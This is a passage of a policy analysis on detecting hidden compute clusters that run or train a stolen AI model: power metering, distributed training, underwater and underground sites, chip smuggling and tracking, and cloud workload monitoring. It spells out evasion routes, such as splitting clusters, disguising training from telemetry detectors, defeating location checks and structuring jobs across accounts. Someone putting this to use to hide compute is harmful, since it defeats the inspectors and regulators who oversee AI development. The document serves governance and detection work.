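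Generating power on site leaves other evidence. A diesel generator supplying 100 kW burns roughly 650 liters a day, so it needs regular fuel deliveries. A gas generator may have a meter, and an investigator could request its records. Supplying the same average power from solar would take about 2,500 square meters of panels in a sunny place, plus large batteries for the night. An investigator could see the panels in satellite images, but many farms and warehouses have arrays that size.

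A cluster hidden in a cover business is harder to detect because the business uses electricity for its own purposes. In a cold store that averages 500 kW, another 100 kW could come from a hot month or a failing compressor. The utility might notice if the load jumped and stayed high, but not if the cluster had been there since the business opened. In that case, investigators could compare the electricity use with the business's sales, floor space and equipment, which requires tax records or a visit. At a declared 10 MW data center, the same 100 kW is 1 percent of the load, well within normal variation.

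A state that controls its own utility can withhold a secret cluster's records or include the cluster in a military base's bill. A foreign intelligence service might steal the records, but it would have to trust that they were complete. National totals would not help, because even a 10 MW cluster would account for only about a hundred-thousandth of China's average demand. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) explains that when operators spread inference over many small urban sites, fluctuations in the sites' power demand tend to cancel out, which makes each site even harder to pick out from regional data.

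At declared sites, a treaty could let inspectors install their own meters instead of relying on the state's records. Kimpson and colleagues suggest clamping a meter onto a data center's input cable and securing it against tampering.

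## What changes if the cluster is buried, submerged or split across sites?

An electricity meter is most useful for detecting a cluster when the whole load runs through one cable. An operator can weaken that signal by dividing the cluster among several buildings, or can avoid using an ordinary building by putting the chips underground or under the sea. The operator still has to buy the chips, and they still use about the same total electricity and give off the same heat.

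### Inference is the easiest job to split

Each copy of a model answers its own users, so copies in different cities don't need to be connected. One server of eight H200s can hold a trillion-parameter model, and 100 chips would fill a dozen such servers. If each server were at a different address, each site would draw about 11 kW, similar to a restaurant or small shop. Its internet traffic wouldn't stand out either. A server running at the rate SemiAnalysis measured for Kimi reads and writes about 7,600 tokens per second. At roughly four bytes per token, that is a quarter of a megabit per second, or about a twentieth of a high-definition video stream.

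A site normally has to hold at least one full copy of the model. For a five-trillion-parameter model, that takes about five linked H100 servers and at least 40 kW of power.

An operator with a small cluster gains little by splitting it. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites, aircraft and electricity records to miss 100 H100-equivalents even in a single building. Splitting matters more at 10 MW, where the cooling equipment can look out of place. A hundred sites of 100 kW each would look ordinary, but the operator would have to keep all of them secret.

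### Reinforcement learning over the internet

Prime Intellect, an American company that develops training methods for scattered computers, tested splitting RL between one central cluster and many volunteers' machines by training a 32-billion-parameter model (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). In each round, the central cluster sent out the current weights, and the volunteers' machines wrote 4,096 attempts at math and programming problems. Other computers checked a sample of these attempts, and the central cluster then trained on the attempts.

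Sending the 62 GB of weights took about 14 minutes, at 590 megabits per second. The central cluster kept training during the transfer, using attempts written by a slightly older version of the model. The team reports minimal idle time but gives no percentage. In the run with longer answers, collecting enough attempts took 29 minutes and training on them took only 21, so the cluster may have been idle more than the team suggests.

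Writing the attempts took about 4.5 times as much computation as training on them, so most of the hardware could be scattered while the training cluster stayed in one place. The resulting model scored 78.8 percent on a 2024 math competition, compared with 76.6 percent for the starting model. The gain was modest, but the starting model had already been through a lot of RL. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the report on the company's next model, describes the same framework for training and writing attempts in parallel.

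A larger model would be harder to split this way. At 590 megabits per second, a trillion-parameter model stored at 8 bits would take almost four hours to send, so the scattered servers would be using older weights. Training only a small adapter would avoid most of that delay, so RL on a large stolen model may not need a large building.

### Pretraining splits worst

Pretraining normally needs constant communication between chips, so most attempts to spread it over distant sites use a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training. Each site trains its own copy of the model for dozens or hundreds of steps. The sites then combine their changes and continue from the same new weights. In a simulation with models the size of Llama 405B and DeepSeek-V3, *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) found that chips could stay busy nearly all the time with a connection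 of 4 gigabits per second, compared with 1,000 for conventional training.

*INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) gave an early measurement of the communication delays when training is split across sites. Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model for 42 days in up to eight data centers on three continents. Each server worked alone for 38 minutes between exchanges with the others. An exchange typically took under two minutes when all the servers were in the United States, and almost eight when they were spread around the world.

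By March 2026, a group led by the company Covenant AI had trained a model seven times larger with less waiting. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants trained for 20 minutes at a time, then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, which software had compressed more than 146-fold. Their connections were no faster than good home broadband, at 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. At least 70 participants joined at some point.

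| Run | Parameters | Sites | Chips | Time lost to communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024), US only | 10 billion | not stated | up to 112 H100s | 4% |
| INTELLECT-1 (2024), worldwide | 10 billion | up to 8 data centers | up to 112 H100s | 17% |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025), RL | 32 billion | not stated | mixed types | "minimal" |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | up to 20 participants at once, 17 on average | at least 8 B200s each | 5.5% |

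Covenant-72B performed about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained on nearly twice as much text. It is still far from the frontier, and its training run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a two-hundredth of the 10²⁶ FLOP associated with leading models. A participant with the minimum hardware, a server of eight B200s that draws only about 15 kW, would have been very hard to find by its power use or heat.

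*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind also trained a 12-billion-parameter model this way, across four US regions connected at 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Models trained with the method averaged 64.1 percent on benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for conventionally trained models.

Training across several sites loses time to communication. It also makes less progress than the same computation would in one cluster, because the sites' copies of the model drift apart before their changes are combined. Rahman estimated this loss of progress for training runs of about two years, across sites with at most 16 H100-equivalents each and connections of 100 megabits per second.

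| Useful training compute | Sites | Share of computation that is useful | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | 80% | $1.6 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | 37% | $31 million |
| 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (Llama 3.1 405B) | 625 | 15% | $441 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | 39% | $3.8 billion |

The share in the last row is not directly comparable with the others, because each copy of the model in that run is split across two sites and the copies combine their changes every 3 steps instead of every 18 or 19. The table also makes the largest run look more effective than it would be. Small sites have too little memory for a model of the ideal size, and Rahman calculates that the 10²⁶ FLOP run would produce a model no better than one from a well-planned run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in one data center.

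These estimates rest on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, so the larger rows are very uncertain. The smaller rows are more worrying for inspectors, since a company or state could plausibly use 34 sites. Scher and Thiergart predicted in 2024 that distributed training would force inspectors to monitor fairly small data centers, and the Covenant run supports that prediction. But someone who steals a finished model doesn't need to pretrain one, and Rahman considers fine-tuning and RL easier to distribute than pretraining.

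### What do extra sites cost the operator?

Every site needs a lease, an electricity account, deliveries, and someone to install and repair the machines. Rahman argues that more people could therefore report an operation with more sites. Rahman rates rewards for whistleblowers as highly effective against private operators but not against states, since a program run by one country can't easily reach insiders in another. Monitoring internet traffic works poorly against both, because the data is encrypted and the volume can be lower than an ordinary household's.

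If each site has a 2 percent chance of being discovered per year, independent of the others, the chance that searchers find at least one is 2 percent for a single site, 22 percent for 12 sites and 92 percent for 125. The last figure corresponds to a 1,000-chip cluster with one eight-chip server at each site. Splitting the cluster makes a first discovery less likely only if the risk at each site falls by a larger factor than the number of sites grows. The risk from satellite searches may fall that much, since a smaller site has less cooling equipment, but the risk from suspicious deliveries or employee tips probably doesn't.

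The sites are also likely to have something in common, such as a supplier, a bank account or a technician, so finding one can lead investigators to the rest. Any server running the model holds all or a large part of its weights, so seizing one gives investigators strong evidence of what the operator is running.

Finding one site doesn't necessarily stop the work. When one copy of a model used for inference goes offline, copies at other sites keep running. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a training system in which a central program combines updates from the sites that have reported and skips the rest. With eight groups of chips and frequent simulated failures, the system did useful work 88 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent for conventional training without any way to work around failures. The simulation covered hardware failures, not police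 raids, but a site losing power has much the same effect on the rest of the network in either case.

Rahman therefore recommends inspecting suspected sites at the same time. The INTELLECT-1 training run offers some support for this. It coped with servers leaving gradually, but when four of twelve dropped out together, training became unstable and the team had to go back to a saved version.

### Underwater data centers

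Seawater can remove heat without chillers or cooling towers, which searchers look for in satellite images. Teague and colleagues examined whether a state could use seawater cooling to hide a training cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents. They assumed the cluster would draw 150 to 200 MW and occupy 75 to 100 sealed pods on the seabed.

Existing underwater data centers are much smaller. From 2018 to 2020, Microsoft's Project Natick ran a 240 kW pod of 864 servers at a depth of 36 meters off the Orkney Islands in Scotland. Microsoft ended the project in 2024. The Chinese company Highlander operates pods of about 400 servers each off Hainan, and hasn't disclosed which chips they contain. It also has a 2.3 MW facility near Shanghai that is only partly submerged. The American company Subsea Cloud advertises a pod of about 1 MW in a shipping container, but Teague and colleagues found no independent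 confirmation that any of its pods are operating.

The main obstacle to large-scale training underwater is maintenance. When Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, the cluster had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Technicians often fix such problems by reseating a cable connector or cleaning an optical fiber, which they can't do inside a sealed pod. An operator could install spare machines and connections, but this would be expensive. Fewer than 1 percent of Natick's servers failed in two years, a much lower rate than on land, but those servers contained no AI chips.

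Failures would do less harm to a pod used for inference, because a failed server takes only its own copy of the model out of service. At Meta's rate, 1,000 chips would have about 170 interruptions a year. If a tenth of those permanently disabled a server, the pod would lose about 17 of its 125 servers a year. An operator who cares more about secrecy than efficiency could tolerate that loss.

### Could anyone see or hear a pod?

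To find out whether the waste heat would show at the surface, Teague and colleagues treated the sea as a stream flowing past the cluster:

Temperature rise = heat output ÷ (heat capacity of water × current speed × cluster width × mixing depth)

Warming a cubic meter of seawater by 1 °C takes about 4 million joules. If a submerged cluster 100 meters wide releases 200 MW of heat that mixes through the top 10 meters of water, a current of 0.17 meters per second keeps the temperature rise to 0.3 °C. The surface temperature naturally varies by at least that much, and coastal currents are usually faster. In a calm lake, where the water moves at only 0.005 meters per second, 150 MW would warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4 °C, enough for a satellite to detect.

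Sound travels better. The transformers in the pods would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, twice the frequency of the electricity supply. Teague and colleagues estimate that a floating microphone could pick up the whole cluster from 5 to 20 km away. A country's territorial waters extend 22 km from its coast, so a foreign navy would probably have to place the microphone inside them. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations produce the same hum, so the searcher would also need a sonar survey of the seabed to identify the source.

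All these signals are much weaker for a single 1 MW pod. The right-hand column below shows the results of the same formulas for a pod 20 meters long.

| | 100,000 H100-equivalents | One 1 MW pod |
|---|---|---|
| Warming in a 0.17 m/s current | 0.3 °C | 0.007 °C |
| Warming in a calm lake | 0.7–2.4 °C | 0.07–0.24 °C |
| Range of a floating microphone | 5–20 km | about 0.2–3 km |

The acoustic estimate could be off by 15 decibels in either direction, so the ranges are rough. Even so, a searcher would have to know almost exactly where the pod was before a microphone could help. Thermal satellites would probably miss it even in a lake, partly because a satellite such as Landsat has thermal pixels 100 meters wide, and the warm patch might cover only part of one.

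A large underwater cluster is easier to spot while it is being built than while it is running, because construction takes place at shipyards and on the surface. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and the yards that build them have the skills to make the pods that hold the servers. About 60 ships worldwide lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay heavy power cables. Satellites can photograph the yards and follow the ships, including any that switch off their tracking transponders. Once the pods are in place, neither visible light nor radar reaches them from above. A cluster finished before monitoring began could therefore escape notice until it needed repairs.

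This advantage is also smaller for smaller clusters. Natick's pod was about the size of a shipping container, and a 1 MW supply cable doesn't require one of the largest cable ships. Installing one pod might look like ordinary marine engineering. The pod would still need electricity, most likely through a cable from shore that a utility could meter.

### Underground sites

A cluster in a mine or tunnel is much easier to repair than one on the seabed, and it has no visible building to give away its size. But an operator who digs a new hall has to dispose of the rock. A hall for 1,000 H100s might cover 200 square meters and be 5 meters high. Digging it would produce about 1,500 cubic meters of loose rock, or 100 large truckloads. A hall for 100,000 H100s would produce 10,000 truckloads, which could show up in satellite images as a growing heap or steady traffic. An operator who uses an existing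 mine avoids most of this digging.

A buried cluster's heat still has to reach the surface. Rock conducts heat poorly, so if the hall were 20 °C warmer than its surroundings, after a month the walls would be absorbing only around 1 percent of a 1 MW cluster's output. To remove the rest by ventilation, with air leaving 15 °C warmer than it entered, fans would have to move 55 cubic meters per second. Even at an air speed of 10 meters per second, that takes a shaft more than 2.5 meters across. The opening might stand out in a thermal image on a winter night, but working mines, subways and road tunnels also have large ventilation shafts. Water can carry the same heat through a much narrower pipe, at about 24 liters per second, if there is a river, a lake or cooling equipment at the other end to take the heat.

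Burying a cluster doesn't make its power use easier to hide, because a grid connection still has a meter. Diesel generators for a 1 MW cluster would need a 30,000-liter tanker delivery every four or five days and a way to get rid of the exhaust. Some nuclear plants were discovered despite being underground, as a later section describes.

Teague and colleagues consider an underground site an easier way to hide a cluster than the seabed, and a disguised industrial building the easiest option of the three, because equipment can arrive in ordinary shipments and staff can come and go without attracting attention. Once the cluster is running, however, they expect the building to be easier to detect than an underwater site. Their comparison is brief and includes no calculations, but the case for the building is even stronger at 1 MW, because its chillers wouldn't stand out. A state might still prefer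 a mine as protection against an air strike, but an operator who only wants to avoid notice would have little reason to build underground.

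## Can the chips be traced instead of the building?

A cluster in a mine or on the seabed still needs AI chips, and very few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML builds all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC in Taiwan uses these machines to make almost all advanced logic chips, and it also dominates the packaging step that joins a logic chip to its high-speed memory. The memory comes from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. Inspectors could therefore count new chips at a handful of factories.

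Koopmanschap and Barten think such a count is feasible even for very small clusters, because a serial number is as easy to check for one chip as for 10,000. They don't expect secret factories to undermine the count, because a plant that could make frontier chips would be too large and complex to hide today. If tracking failed, governments could still halt production.

Small clusters are hard to find by tracing chips because each needs only a tiny share of the world's supply. If inspectors lost track of 0.1% of 20 million chips, the missing 20,000 would be enough for 200 clusters of 100 chips each.

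### Where the records end

Nvidia's chips go to server makers such as Supermicro and Dell, which typically mount eight in a server and sell the servers to cloud companies, distributors and other customers. These sales leave invoices, shipping papers and serial numbers that an investigator can compare.

Tracing usually fails when the chips are resold abroad. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy says a shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country usually imports the chips legally, relabels them and ships them to China. The shell company then disappears. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), cites sellers who labeled shipments as tea or toys.

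American exporters have little legal reason to follow the chips further. They face criminal penalties only for willful violations, so asking few questions is less risky than one might expect. The Bureau of Industry and Security could investigate, but it had only six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia, according to Grunewald and Fist. Chinese law and a US-China agreement also reportedly limit its investigations inside China.

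Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects the known cases. In the largest, US prosecutors allege that several Supermicro employees diverted $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that was sending it on to China, though the indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth of servers in China. In another case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. These counts don't show where the other roughly 50,000 went, and Epoch AI says that possibly none of them reached China.

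### How many chips are unaccounted for?

Epoch AI counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide in 2025 and traced 15.7 million of them, or 78 percent, to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten classify this kind of tracing as information gathering, which relies on sources such as public documents and sales records.

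It is much easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. Epoch had matched only about 15 percent of the chips to specific data centers at the time. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips had no known owner, enough to supply many hidden clusters. Most of those chips probably do ordinary work for companies that nobody has asked about.

Smuggled chips are more worrying because someone has deliberately hidden where they went. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power and a third of China's. The estimate excludes chips abroad that Chinese customers rent.

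Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways and blended the results:

- **Chips leaving legal channels.** Indictments and news investigations allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduced this figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never arrived. It then scaled the result up on the assumption that authorities and journalists had detected about a quarter of all smuggling. This gave a median of 530,000.
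- **Chips on sale in China.** Reporters had found dozens of vendors. Epoch multiplied a range of 38 to 150 vendors in 2024 by a range of about 200 to 12,000 chips per vendor per year, with other ranges for 2025. It added an allowance for buyers who import chips without a middleman. This gave a median of 700,000.

The detection rate accounts for much of the uncertainty. Epoch based it partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and let it range from 10 to 80 percent. For the same confirmed cases, a rate of 10 percent implies eight times as many smuggled chips as a rate of 80 percent.

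Grunewald and Fist's estimate of 140,000 looks much lower, but it includes all kinds of chips and covers only 2024. An analyst at ChinaTalk later extended it to 2025. The table gives medians, with 90 percent intervals in parentheses.

| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | H100-equivalents, 2024 | H100-equivalents through 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 (20,000–800,000) | 103,000 | not estimated |
| ChinaTalk, building on CNAS | same | same | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
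| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 159,000 | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |

For 2024, the number of chips is similar, but Epoch assumed that more of them were H100s and H200s and fewer were the older A100s, which raises the computing power. The agreement is weaker evidence than it appears because Epoch took the structure and some of the numbers of its vendor calculation from CNAS. The 132 listings that Grunewald and Fist found on three Chinese online marketplaces provide a somewhat different check. The sellers' claims implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, although Grunewald and Fist call the data patchy and probably unreliable.

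### What 1 percent of the smuggled chips could do

One percent of Epoch's median estimate is 6,600 H100-equivalents (2,900 to 16,000 across its range). A cluster of 6,600 H100s would draw 6.6 to 9.2 MW, which is below the 10 MW above which satellite searches become fairly reliable. The same number of H200s would fill 825 servers and could run about 9,200 coding agents at the Artificial Analysis rate, or finish a fine-tuning run of 10²³ FLOP in about half a day.

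A hundredth of that cluster is 66 chips, or eight servers, enough for about 90 agents. Smuggling on the scale Epoch describes would therefore let a small group obtain the hardware for a stolen model without anyone noticing a change in the total. A state may not need smugglers, since it could set aside chips it bought legally before an agreement began.

### Registries, inspections and hidden trackers

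A chip registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and location. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include one. Owners would have to report every sale, move and disposal, and inspectors would have to check that the chips were at their registered locations. Otherwise an owner could report chips as scrapped and keep using them.

Grunewald and Fist suggest a more modest step, which is for the Bureau of Industry and Security to require notice whenever someone exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled chip. They believe the agency already has the authority to do this. A notice depends on the filer's honesty, but it gives investigators a named owner to question when a chip goes missing.

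Sellers can also investigate their customers before a sale and visit them afterward. They are more likely to check large orders, so an order for two or three servers would probably get much less attention. One broker arranged the sale of 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, to a Chinese electrical appliance company. According to Epoch AI, the order was so large that Nvidia's rules required its staff to inspect the installation. Epoch's database leaves out known failures but includes this order, so the inspection apparently didn't stop it.

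Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had also secretly placed location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers that they thought were at high risk of diversion to China. A tracker can reveal a smuggling route and the warehouse at the end of it. But officials have to choose the shipment in advance, and the tracker stops being useful once a smuggler finds it or separates it from the servers.

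### How a signal's delay gives away a location

GPS signals are too weak to reach chips inside a data center, and they are easy to fake. Most proposals for tracking installed chips instead use the time a message takes to travel. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip returns a reply signed with a secret key stored inside it. The signature tells the server which chip answered, and the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

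Maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

If a landmark in Kuala Lumpur receives a chip's reply after 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 300,000 km/s × 0.005 s ÷ 2 = 750 km. A reply from a chip in southern China, around 2,000 km away, would take at least 13 milliseconds. Slow equipment or a roundabout cable route can make the chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer, because its signal can't travel faster than light.

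The resulting location is precise enough to identify a country but not a building. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, puts the median accuracy at about 60 miles. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites an estimate from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology of about 20 miles at best. A circle with a 20-mile radius covers more than 3,000 square kilometers, enough to contain a city.

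A smuggled chip would most likely not respond at all. Investigators would still know which chip had stopped reporting, when it stopped and who last owned it, so they could start with that owner instead of searching millions of buildings. But they would also have to rule out broken chips and machines that are offline.

The system would be cheap compared with the chips it tracks. Transformer reports estimates of less than $1 million for the software update and about $25,000 a year for each of 100 to 500 landmark servers, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total for the servers. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s. Two sources told Reuters that Alphabet already uses something similar to track its AI chips across its data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

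Someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its secret key, which would let another machine in an approved country answer delay checks in the chip's place. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware. The method recognized chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Extracting keys probably takes skills that states have and ordinary smugglers lack, so delay checks should work better against smugglers.

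### Nvidia's tracking software and the Chip Security Act

Nvidia, which sells most of the chips in question, now has its own tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. It uses server data as well as signal delay, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it will require the tool for "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, outside the United States. Customers will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits.

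Fleet Intelligence covered just over 100,000 chips at the time of the announcement, or roughly half a percent of the 20.2 million in Epoch's 2025 count. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia has not given a start date, a list of chips or a penalty for companies that refuse. The signed replies the tool relies on reportedly work only on Nvidia's two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. If so, the requirement will do little to trace H100s and H200s, which are more than capable of running a stolen model.

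The Chip Security Act would turn tracking from a company policy into a legal duty. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. The revised text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad. The mechanism must make it possible to verify whether someone has diverted the chip.

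Besides delay checks, periodic audits at the customer's site would qualify as a permitted mechanism. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when auditors are coming can rearrange the hardware before they arrive. This is a serious weakness for small clusters, since a few servers can be moved in a van.

The Chip Security Act was not law as of December 4, 2026, but its prospects had improved. In November it was one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defense bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach three chip-export bills, probably including the Act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. Attaching the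 Act would greatly improve its chances, because Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century.

### Objections from China and the chip industry

Chinese authorities have questioned the security of Nvidia's chips, apparently in part because of the proposed tracking law. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no kill switches or backdoors, and that adding them would be a bad idea. It also worries that foreign customers will stop trusting its products. Transformer describes a fear that tracking would push buyers toward Huawei and other suppliers that the United States cannot monitor.

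Supporters reply that a delay check reveals only a rough location and none of the data on the chip. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* adds that the bill "explicitly forbids" backdoors and kill switches. But the text it quotes says only that the bill may not be read as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's function, such as a kill switch, which doesn't stop a manufacturer from adding one. A Chinese customer would also have to trust that Nvidia's software does only what the company describes. An independent review of the software could ease some of this concern, though probably not for a government that expects American agencies to exploit any access they have.

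The industry also objects on practical grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Critics of the original bill also pointed out that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years, while the bill allowed 180 days. But the advanced chips already contain the keys, so the change may need only a software update, and the revised bill allows a year.

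The claim that tracing is infeasible is now much weaker. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist and cosponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this," Newsroom America reports. Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm the account. Its decision to require Fleet Intelligence less than three weeks later is better evidence, since the company would probably not make customers use a tool it thought could not work. The commercial objection is harder to dismiss, because lost sales depend on what foreign buyers believe about the chips.

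### Chips that tracking would miss

Tracking that begins in 2027 won't recover chips that disappeared from the records before then. Officials could ask owners to install new software on older chips, but someone who bought them from a smuggler would have no reason to comply. Older chips will matter less as they fail and models outgrow them, but that could take years, and a group that wants to run one particular stolen model doesn't need chips that can run newer ones.

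China's own production is a larger gap for any scheme that the United States runs alone. Huawei designs AI chips that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes, outside the reach of American export rules on finished chips. Huawei also allegedly obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC through front companies, despite TSMC's records, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. For now, Chinese developers seem to prefer American hardware. Grunewald and Fist found that only two of 22 notable models developed exclusively in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. Chinese chips could still be good enough to run a stolen model, even if developers avoid them for frontier training. Inspectors could count those chips only if China agreed to open its factories to them.

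Most proposals also leave out consumer hardware. Tracking every gaming card would mean tracking a very large number of ordinary buyers, so a hobbyist's slow desktop would probably stay off any registry.

Even a perfect registry shows only where a chip is and who owns it. An unauthorized model can run on a chip in its approved rack, and if a cloud company owns the chip, the person running the model may be a remote customer.

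## Can cloud companies notice a stolen model on rented chips?

A thief who rents chips doesn't need to buy hardware or have a building or cooling equipment. Eight H200s, enough to run a trillion-parameter model, rent for about $12,000 a month, and the customer can be in another country. The cloud company knows where the chips are and who pays for them, but it usually doesn't know what they are computing. Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that providers have the technical ability to monitor customers' workloads but generally say they don't, partly to protect privacy.

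### What a provider can see without reading customer data

The 2024 paper *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes using cloud companies to help enforce AI rules. It argues that these companies already have most of the information they need to estimate a job's type and size. They can collect this information without opening the customer's files.

| Record | What it suggests about the job | Why it can mislead |
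|---|---|---|
| Identity, payment, IP addresses | nothing directly | the customer may be a front for someone else |
| Number and type of chips | hundreds of linked chips suggest training | large inference services use hundreds too |
| Duration | training runs end, while a service may run for months | a group may need a model for only a week |
| Memory use | full training needs far more than inference | training a small adapter needs only about twice as much |
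| Traffic between servers | heavy, regular exchanges suggest training | a very large model needs linked servers just to run |
| Internet traffic | a steady flow of requests and answers suggests inference | agents working on stored files may send very little |
| Power and chip activity | long periods near full power suggest training | busy inference can also be steady |

These records don't identify the model because they reflect little about its weights beyond their size and layout. A stolen trillion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up roughly as much memory as Kimi K2.5, which anyone can download, and would probably draw similar power. The provider might notice a 600 GB upload when the rental begins, but companies routinely upload their own models and data.

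### How well can software recognize training?

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed two unsolved problems: classifying cloud customers' jobs without invading their privacy, and classifying jobs that customers try to disguise. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) have made substantial progress on both in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. Their program takes nine readings a second from counters built into Nvidia chips, such as power, temperature and memory use. They tested it on about 1,400 runs of training, inference and other work, including cryptocurrency mining and video processing. It detected 98.9 percent of training and misclassified 3 percent of the other work as training.

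Training is hard to disguise because it takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference. The customer can spread the extra work out or mix it with other jobs, but can't eliminate it. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari invented ways to disguise training and retrained a detection program to recognize them. When they tested the program on a type of disguise it hadn't been trained on, its accuracy averaged 95 percent.

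The detector's accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent when an evader who had studied an earlier version tried new disguises. It did worst on adapter training, which is also the cheapest way to alter a large stolen model. But it caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that ran on several chips at once, and adapter training on a trillion-parameter model takes about 16 H100s, so this weakness may matter less for large models. Reinforcement learning would probably be harder to recognize, since most of it is inference.

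Gargiulo and Kulp measured power directly at the chip and found that their detector did worse on unfamiliar disguises than on unfamiliar models. This helps a provider recognize training in general, but it suggests that different models leave similar power traces.

Even a perfect training detector would miss a thief who only runs the stolen model, and it would flag every customer who lawfully fine-tunes a model. A detector that mistook 3 percent of inference jobs for training would add about 300 false alarms for every 10,000 ordinary inference jobs.

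### Splitting a job among accounts

Rules that require providers to report large training jobs give customers a reason to split them up. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the practice of dividing a large bank deposit into smaller ones to avoid a reporting requirement. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that providers could detect it under five assumptions:

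- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the training of a frontier model.
- Providers can record each job's computing power, duration and data traffic without reading its contents.
- They verify their customers' identities.
- They share information about large jobs with one another or with a regulator.
- The developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. Seferis and Fist count a delay to three years or more as success, because the resulting model would be out of date.

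The proposed method first compares each job with three thresholds, for total operations, operations per second, and the speed of the connections between servers. It classifies a job as training if the job exceeds all three thresholds, and as potential training if it exceeds one or two. The suggested threshold for total operations is 10²⁴, a hundredth of the 10²⁶ at which a now-revoked US order required developers to report training runs. The lower threshold is meant to catch pieces of a larger run.

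The second step adds up each customer's suspicious jobs, combining jobs that ran one after another and simultaneous jobs that exchanged a lot of data. The provider refers the customer for inspection if the total reaches the legal threshold, or if the combined speed is high enough to train a frontier model within three or four years.

Seferis and Fist support the method with arguments rather than experiments. Splitting a training run into consecutive jobs doesn't help the customer hide it, because the provider adds the jobs together. A customer can disguise a job by adding other activity, but can't remove the computation that training needs. Simultaneous jobs have to exchange updates, and for a frontier model those updates would be large and regular enough to notice even if they were reduced a thousandfold.

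The exception they identify is training that needs almost no communication between sites. They considered this unproven at scale because the experiments they cited had reached only a billion parameters. The Covenant-72B run has since trained a model 72 times larger, which weakens that argument. But its participants still exchanged updates about every 20 minutes, which would have produced the regular pattern the method looks for.

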